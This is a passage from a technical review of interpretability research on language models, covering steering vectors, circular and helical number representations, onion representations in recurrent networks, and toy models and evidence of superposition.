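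Braun found two properties of the activations that predict how reliably steering works. Steering is more reliable when the differences for individual questions point in similar directions. If two questions give differences of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), their average represents both well. If they give (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which is short and poorly aligned with either. Steering is also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated along the steering vector. Developers can check both properties before relying on a vector.

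Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the differences would also point in different directions if the set of questions mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction. The problem would then be the choice of feature, as it was with black and white in Othello.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that works may therefore be only one of many that push the model towards the same answer.

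## Do circular and other non-linear representations refute the linear hypothesis?

Days of the week are the best-known candidate counterexample to the strong form of the linear hypothesis. They form a cycle, so they can't be arranged along a line with every day next to both of its neighbours.

### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two features fill two dimensions, so they first defined when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or never active together, as "poodle" and "beagle" might be. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates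 are usually both active, and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, so they aren't independent. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for candidate non-linear representations. Because a sparse autoencoder can use only a few dictionary entries at a time, it should cover a circle with many entries, each pointing at a slightly different part of it. The researchers therefore grouped GPT-2's dictionary entries into 1,000 clusters by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order, and their scores ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. But the researchers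 had already spotted the three GPT-2 circles by eye, and they couldn't say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

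In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then intervened on the activations at the weekday's token. They set the circle's two dimensions to the point for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. This is good evidence that these models use the circle to determine the day.

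### Do models add by rotating?

A circle would make weekday arithmetic easy. Put Monday at 0° and each later day another 360/7, or 51.4°, further round. Saturday is then at 257.1°, which is the point (−0.22, −0.97). Moving forward two days is a rotation by 102.9°, which takes any point (*x*, *y*) to

(−0.22*x* − 0.97*y*, 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*)

Rotating Saturday's point, which is at 257.1°, by two days (102.9°) gives (1, 0) after rounding, which is Monday. The week wraps around without an extra step because the two angles add up to 360°. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use such rotations.

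Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that larger models do ordinary addition in a similar way. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the activation vector for a number *a* as a fixed matrix times nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because it combines a line with four circles. On the *T* = 10 circle, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 7 and 37 share a point. Adding 25 to 37 on this circle means starting at the angle for 37, which is 252°, and turning by the angle for 25, which is 180°. The result is 72°, the angle for 62 and every other number ending in 2.

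"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by patching. In GPT-J, patching in the full activation vector for a number raised the score of the correct sum by up to 8.34. Patching in a helix fit to that vector raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the top nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it is probably only part of how these models represent numbers.

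These number circles also matter for months and weekdays. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output the expected sum, or sometimes that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Before converting the sum to a month, the model also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both mean September and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

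The finding by Feucht and colleagues doesn't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the weekday before the model did the addition. The circle can store which day or month the question is about even if the model doesn't add by rotating it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.

### One-dimensional or linear?

Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the toy-model paper had conflated two claims, that each feature has one dimension and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim means that when two features are present, their vectors add, and that when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer without changing direction. Olah considers this claim much deeper. If it is false,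 "it's back to the drawing board", but if it is true, most interpretability work can adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change.

Weekday circles are compatible with the second claim. The angle can represent the day, while the distance from zero represents how strongly the feature is present. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the overall shape was closer to a cone, with the circle growing as the feature became more intense. Linear probes can also still pick out individual days. On a circle of radius 1, Tuesday extends 1 unit along its own direction, while Monday and Wednesday extend only 0.62 along it and the other days less, so a probe along that direction with a threshold of 0.8 detects only Tuesday.

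One could still describe the circle as several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Olah suggested that treating it as a single feature would be more natural if the points between the days meant something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday. Researchers call such a continuous curve or surface a feature manifold.

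Engels and colleagues largely accept Olah's distinction. An early version of their paper was titled "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", and the published title adds "One-Dimensionally" before "Linear". The helix is similar, because a fixed matrix times nine values always lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions. Lee and colleagues still list circles and helices as counterexamples to the strong form, along with a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. The disagreement is about the definition rather than the data, since Lee and colleagues are right if "direction" means a single line.

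Defenders such as Olah need to show more than that a circle lies in a linear subspace, because any seven points fit in six dimensions and the whole activation space is itself a linear subspace. Their claim has content only because the circle needs few dimensions and because features are supposed to add and scale. A counterexample would have to need many dimensions, or fail to add or scale.

### Onion representations

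*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a non-linear representation in small recurrent networks. These networks read one token at a time and store their memory of the sequence in a single vector, called the state. The researchers trained them to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them.

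They first assumed that the state had a separate linear subspace for each position. To test this, they learned the best-fitting subspaces, replaced the value in one position's subspace with the value from another sequence, and checked whether the output changed to match. They then repeated the test with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the success rate in percent for states of different sizes, with the non-linear "onion" intervention in the last row.

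| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, so they must have stored the tokens somehow. Csordás and colleagues noticed that these networks scaled down each new token more than the last. With invented scales, the state after reading "b a c" might be

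*v*(b) + 0.1 *v*(a) + 0.01 *v*(c)

where *v* is a token's vector. The largest term determines the first output, b. The network receives b as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves a as the largest term, and so on, like peeling an onion. To change the second token from a to d, one adds 0.1 × (*v*(d) − *v*(a)). This is the onion intervention, with the vectors and scales learned from data.

This example remains a counterexample despite Olah's reply because it breaks the scaling rule. Making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more intense. Any direction cuts through all the layers, so no linear probe can isolate the second token. The task depends on which token is in which position, and the network doesn't represent that linearly. Its representation could still be called linear if the features were taken to be the 30 symbols, each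 with its own direction and a strength that encodes where the symbol occurred, but those features are not the token-position pairs the task depends on.

The onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses onion representations. The case that the small networks use them also depends on the failure of the linear interventions. That case is stronger because the onion intervention did significantly worse on small networks trained without their own outputs as input, and those networks store positions linearly.

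So the strong form is false as a claim about all neural networks, even by Olah's definition. We can infer little from this about large language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion representations too, but they didn't test this, and their larger networks learned linear solutions. Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

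### What if any map is allowed?

If we stop assuming linearity in response to these cases, we need some other restriction on the representations we search for. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed why searching for representations of any shape doesn't work without one.

They studied a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher learns an invertible map that rearranges the network's activations so that one part represents a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces that part with its value from another input, maps back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Csordás and colleagues' linear tests worked this way, with a rotation as the map.

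Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input exactly, so a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that matches each input with activations producing the output the algorithm would give.

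The problem appeared in experiments as well as in the theorem. The experiments used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana", and tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly. These models can't do the task at all, so the map itself must have carried out the algorithm. Linear maps gave an almost perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance during training.

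Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour the linear hypothesis here, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Researchers who search only for linear maps will also miss non-linear representations such as the onion.

Another possible restriction is that the map must work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that networks implement all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, but argues that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. This requirement would allow non-linear maps but rule out lookup tables.

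Some of the evidence for number circles in Llama 3.1 8B meets this standard. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for the circles on addition problems alone, then used the probes to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers generally changed to the intended ones, although the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size.

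## What do toy models of superposition prove?

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to test whether training produces superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### The toy model

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high *S* means that features are sparse. The network compresses the input into *d* numbers, where *d* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

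*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads every feature back along the direction that stored it. The biases *b* are constants that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance *I*ᵢ:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues first gave the network five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones perpendicular to each other and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 behaved similarly. Superposition began with the less important features and spread to the others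 as sparsity increased. Without the ReLU, the network stored only the most important features, one per dimension, at any sparsity.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the network stores *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is active and a negative *h* means the second is, so the outputs ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*) are correct unless both features are active. In that case *h* is 0 and the network misses both. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing only the first feature gives an error of *p*, so sharing the dimension is better when *p* is below ½. At *p* = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear decoder can't exploit this sparsity,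 because it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues considered three ways a network could handle two features with only one dimension. It could drop the first feature, drop the second, or have both share the dimension. They calculated which arrangement had the lowest error for each combination of sparsity and importance, and trained networks switched between arrangements about as abruptly as the calculation predicted. But the calculation covered only those three arrangements, and in a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reported an exact calculation for a version without biases that revealed another regime, where both features point the same way.

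### The pentagon

The pentagon shows the kinds of mistake superposition causes. It has five directions of length 1, each 72° from the next. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for the two neighbours. The table shows the final outputs for this and two other inputs.

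| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers neighbouring features 1 and 2 when both are active, because each adds 0.31 to the other's reading and the bias subtracts it. Features 1 and 3 suppress each other when both are active. Each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, which is more than the bias subtracts, so it appears in the output although it was absent from the input.

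The bias also lowers a lone feature's output from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network outputs 1 for a lone feature with a value of 1.

The pentagon's usefulness depends on how often it makes mistakes. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on 20% of inputs, and a pair like 1 and 3 is active on about 1%. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would often fail.

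Other regular shapes appeared when Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Depending on how sparse the features were, they formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, with each group perpendicular to the others. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and some evidence supports this. According to Shi and colleagues, a related toy model by Adam Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

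### How many features fit?

The pentagon stores 2.5 features per dimension, but higher-dimensional spaces can store many more. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed that the number depends on how the rest of the network reads the features. The paper distinguishes linear representation, where the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum.

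Suppose that at most *k* features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and that every reading must be within ε of the true value. If no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/*k* in size, the total interference from *k* active features is at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Random directions can meet this condition. The dot products of *n* random directions all stay below μ with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is

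*d* = (2/μ²)(2 ln *n* + ln(1/δ))

With μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a million directions fit in about 6,400 dimensions and a trillion fit in about 12,000. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The limit on how many features can be active at once is much tighter. If ε is 0.5, dot products of 0.1 allow five active features. Allowing 50 requires dot products of 0.01, which by the formula takes about 645,000 dimensions for the same million features. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and linear probes can do much better. The number of dimensions needed for linear reading is roughly proportional to *k*² log *n*, give or take a factor of log *k*.

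A non-linear method from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions. It searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation vector. Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear probe isn't enough to get this advantage, because no threshold can separate an absent feature from a present one once interference gives the absent feature a higher reading.

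These are worst-case guarantees, which must hold even when all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked what is enough for a typical input, where positive and negative interference mostly cancel. Without noise, the answer is

*d* = (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*n*/δ)

For a million features with 50 active, this gives about 7,600 dimensions instead of 645,000. A network that only has to predict ordinary text doesn't need to handle every possible combination of features, so the typical case is probably more relevant. But Vompa's result assumes random directions unrelated to which features occur together, and training may not produce such directions.

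If three features are represented by directions 120° apart and all three are equally active, the directions add up to zero. This gives the same activation vector as no active features, so no method of reading features from the vector can distinguish the two cases.

An efficient arrangement isn't evidence of learning, because random directions are also efficient. For any *n* and *d*, the average squared interference in linear readouts has a lower limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured seven sets of random directions, and all came within 0.05% of that limit.

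### From storing to computing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Each neuron responded to one feature when features were common but to many when features were very rare, and in the second case the network approximated more absolute values than it could have computed with separate neurons for each feature.

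Elhage and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a smaller network. In their example, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an error of only 0.25 to A's. When A is 1, its activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an error of 4 to B's. Another neuron pushes B's output below zero whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

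In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks by hand to find out how far this sharing can go. The main task is to compute the AND of every pair of *n* yes-or-no features, which is 1 when both are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons that read both features 3 and 8, for example, indicates whether both are present. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but if features are sparse, the average stays close to the right answer.

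For large *n*, the number of neurons required grows only about as fast as √*n*, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. When each input has its own dimension, the number grows like a power of log *n*. But these rates are a poor guide to networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound for the second case contains the eighth power of log *n*, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

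Small errors in the stored features would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct these errors between steps. According to their analysis, a network with *d* neurons per layer can then emulate a sparse logical circuit with roughly *d*^1.5 gates per layer.

Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit considered a network design that must be able to output *N* given ANDs in any order, with the weights determining the order. Specifying one order takes about *N* log *N* bits, but a few layers of width *d* have only on the order of *d*² weights. If each weight has limited precision, *N* must grow slightly more slowly than *d*², whereas a layer of that width can store exponentially many features. The limit applies to a design that must handle every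 order, so a network built for one particular function may need fewer neurons.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can read the AND of any pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. A successful probe for "French and about food" is therefore weak evidence that a network learned this combination or uses it.

### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

None of these constructions shows that training would produce such solutions. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a case where it did. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(*x*ᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature, and theirs had a lower error.

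Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried them directly to the output. Because these directions overlap slightly, the connection leaked a little of each feature into the others. The neurons therefore had to fit

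*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* corrects the leak. A network can reduce its error by fitting *Mx* without computing any more ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the leak, *M*, to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.0833 baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leak lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without one. The advantage also grew with the size of *M*, up to a point. This is strong evidence that the network needed the leak, but it doesn't fully explain what the network learned. A solution the researchers built from *M* alone reproduced the general pattern but didn't match the trained network's error.

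Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. Squared error favours computing only one feature (a total of 1 against 1.28), while the fourth power favours partly computing both (0.82 against 1).

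With squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, as did networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8. Each feature used 5–7 neurons, and each neuron served 10–12 features. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

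Most of the trained network's solution can be rebuilt from each feature's set of neurons and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while ignoring half the features gave a loss 28 times as high.

This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, and the choice of loss seems to matter beyond this one network. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks of different sizes and sparsities on a single family of tasks. Interference was 19–32 times the theoretical minimum with squared error, but almost exactly at the minimum with fourth-power error. However, language models train on neither loss, and squared error doesn't always prevent sharing. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks shared neurons even though they were trained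 with it. Those networks had a final ReLU to remove interference, and the lack of one in the 50-neuron network may explain the difference.

A low average error can also hide frequent failures. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that a layer that computes enough functions at once can make a mistake on most inputs even when its expected share of wrong answers is below 10⁻²¹. It recommends that anyone who claims to have found computation in superposition state which standard of accuracy the layer meets. Having fewer neurons than features isn't enough evidence for the claim, because several mechanisms could produce that.

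### What the models assume

The toy model stores features as *h* = *Wx*, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis and can't provide evidence for it. It also leaves out the harder problem of finding unknown features from activations alone, which sparse autoencoders were designed to solve. Shi and colleagues stress that a method can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the directions that produced them.

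Most of these results also assume that features occur independently, but in real data fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the network tended to store them along perpendicular directions. With less room it placed them side by side, and with even less it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. According to Shi and colleagues, later toy models by Lucas Prieto and others arranged correlated features in clusters and circles like those in language models. Interference between such features can help, because "Christmas" makes "December" more likely.

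Sparsity is the most important assumption, and Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks are sparse. Polysemantic neurons, which superposition was meant to explain, don't settle this because they can also form without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Victor Lecomte and others on small networks that had enough dimensions for every feature. Some neurons still came to represent several features because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for more than one feature.

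## Is there superposition in large trained models?

Language models certainly use superposition in one narrow sense. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' vectors can't all be perpendicular, yet the model can tell the tokens apart. But each position starts with only one token, so the embedding never has to store several at once. The superposition hypothesis is the stronger claim that a layer represents many concepts at the same time, out of a set far larger than its number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues call this "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models.

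### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

The usual evidence is that many neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would several other things.

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition if a network stores its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover the features, rather than by how neurons respond. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, adds that training noise can have a similar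 effect. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to store information redundantly.

Two features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance, even in a network with room for both. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) estimates how often this happens in small autoencoders with a penalty that pushes each feature towards a single neuron, usually the one with the largest starting weight for it. With *m* neurons, the probability that two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron is 1/*m*. Half the time those weights have opposite signs, and then the final ReLU removes the interference and nothing in training separates the features. Since *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs, roughly *n*²/(4*m*) neurons should end up with two features. For 256 features, that is about 64 neurons in a network of 256 and about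 4 in a network of 4,096.

The experiments matched this formula well, but each input contained only one feature, so having features share a neuron did not hurt performance. If features sometimes occurred together, this would cause errors, and training might undo the sharing.

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because of how researchers label them. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "investment bank" might be detecting a single feature, the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations for pairs of words that shared a spelling, a meaning, both or neither. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared spelling made activations more similar than a shared meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word used in two senses and 0.076 for two synonyms.

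When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this, 6.5–10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. Even so, most of the flagged neurons need another explanation.

### Counting features

A direct demonstration would count the features in a layer and find more of them than dimensions. But the count depends on how a feature is defined, and some definitions presuppose the answer. The toy-model paper defines features as properties that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This assumes that features share neurons only because the network has too few, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

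Researchers can't use sparse autoencoders to count a model's features either, because they choose the size of the dictionary themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 1, 2.7 and 11.7 million of these entries activated at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. The model was the same each time, so these can't all be its number of features. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

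Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their work did little to test the theory. They called dictionary learning the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses", meaning superposition and linear representation. They also wrote that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating" whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes.

A fairer count would start from concepts that researchers choose in advance. They would have to show that one decoder can recover all the concepts to a stated accuracy, and that there are more concepts than dimensions. The concepts would also have to vary independently. Otherwise, a model could store a date as a single number, and researchers could count hundreds of yes-or-no concepts read from it, such as "before 1900" and "before 1901".

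In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues started from named features, including compound words, and looked for them with sparse probes, which can read only a few neurons at a time. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they found that early layers tend to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features. If so, the amount of superposition depends on the layer. But sparse probes measure how concentrated a feature is in particular neurons. A feature would be spread over several polysemantic neurons under superposition, and also if the features were perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons.

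### Does loss depend on width as superposition predicts?

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested a numerical prediction about loss, or prediction error, instead of counting features. They first trained toy models on features of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

With strong weight decay, the networks stored only the most common features, and most of the loss came from the ones they left out. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1), where *m* is the number of dimensions. When Liu and colleagues pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the networks stored all the features, and most of the loss came from interference. Many vectors spread out in *m* dimensions have an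 average squared overlap of about 1/*m*, and the loss fell at about that rate for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, and the vector that the output layer uses to score the token as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. For the loss *L*, they fitted

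*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *L*₀

with a separate constant *L*₀ for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. The toy model therefore predicts an exponent near 0 if there is little superposition and near 1 if there is a lot.

The result on overlaps is weak evidence, because random vectors in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. A randomly initialised output layer would therefore give the same result. Liu and colleagues compared their toy models with random vectors, but did not do this for the language models. The output layer has more vectors than dimensions regardless of what the model learns, because engineers give every token a vector.

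The exponent is more informative, since it could easily have come out far from 1. But wider models usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the loss from processing in the layers may fall at a similar rate. They also mention a rival theory that predicts the same 1/*m* without superposition, because parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. A stronger test would train language models of equal size with different amounts of superposition, as Liu and colleagues did with their toy models. Shi and colleagues consider the link empirical, with its mechanism still to be established.

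### Features that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied how networks store correlated features by training toy-model autoencoders on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress and rebuild this list.

Overlap can help with such data. For example, if two words always appear together, the network can store both as vectors of length 0.71 in the same direction. When both words are present, each word's reading gets 0.5 from its own vector and 0.5 from the other's, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Sharing a direction also lowers the weight decay penalty, which grows with the total squared length of the vectors. That total is 1 here, compared with 2 for two separate vectors of length 1. In general, storing *n* features separately and filtering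 out the interference requires a total squared length of about *n*, while using correlations to compress them into *m* dimensions requires only *m*. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000 respectively.

The trained networks behaved this way. With 200 dimensions, they grouped related words, such as those about sport. The grouping weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" were near the months they occur with.

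Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the raw word data using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The circles of months that Engels and colleagues found in language models may therefore reflect which words occur together. But an autoencoder for word lists is much simpler than a language model, and a language model could still use such a circle for calculation.

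These results also make it less clear what counts as superposition. Prieto and colleagues would describe the two words above as two features in superposition, but one could equally say that the network stores a single feature, the pair. And because features can be correlated, a large overlap between two directions doesn't necessarily mean that the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

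### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models, including Qwen3 and Gemini, are mixtures of experts. A router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, instead of through one large MLP layer. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares an ordinary network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to toy mixtures of experts that divide the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

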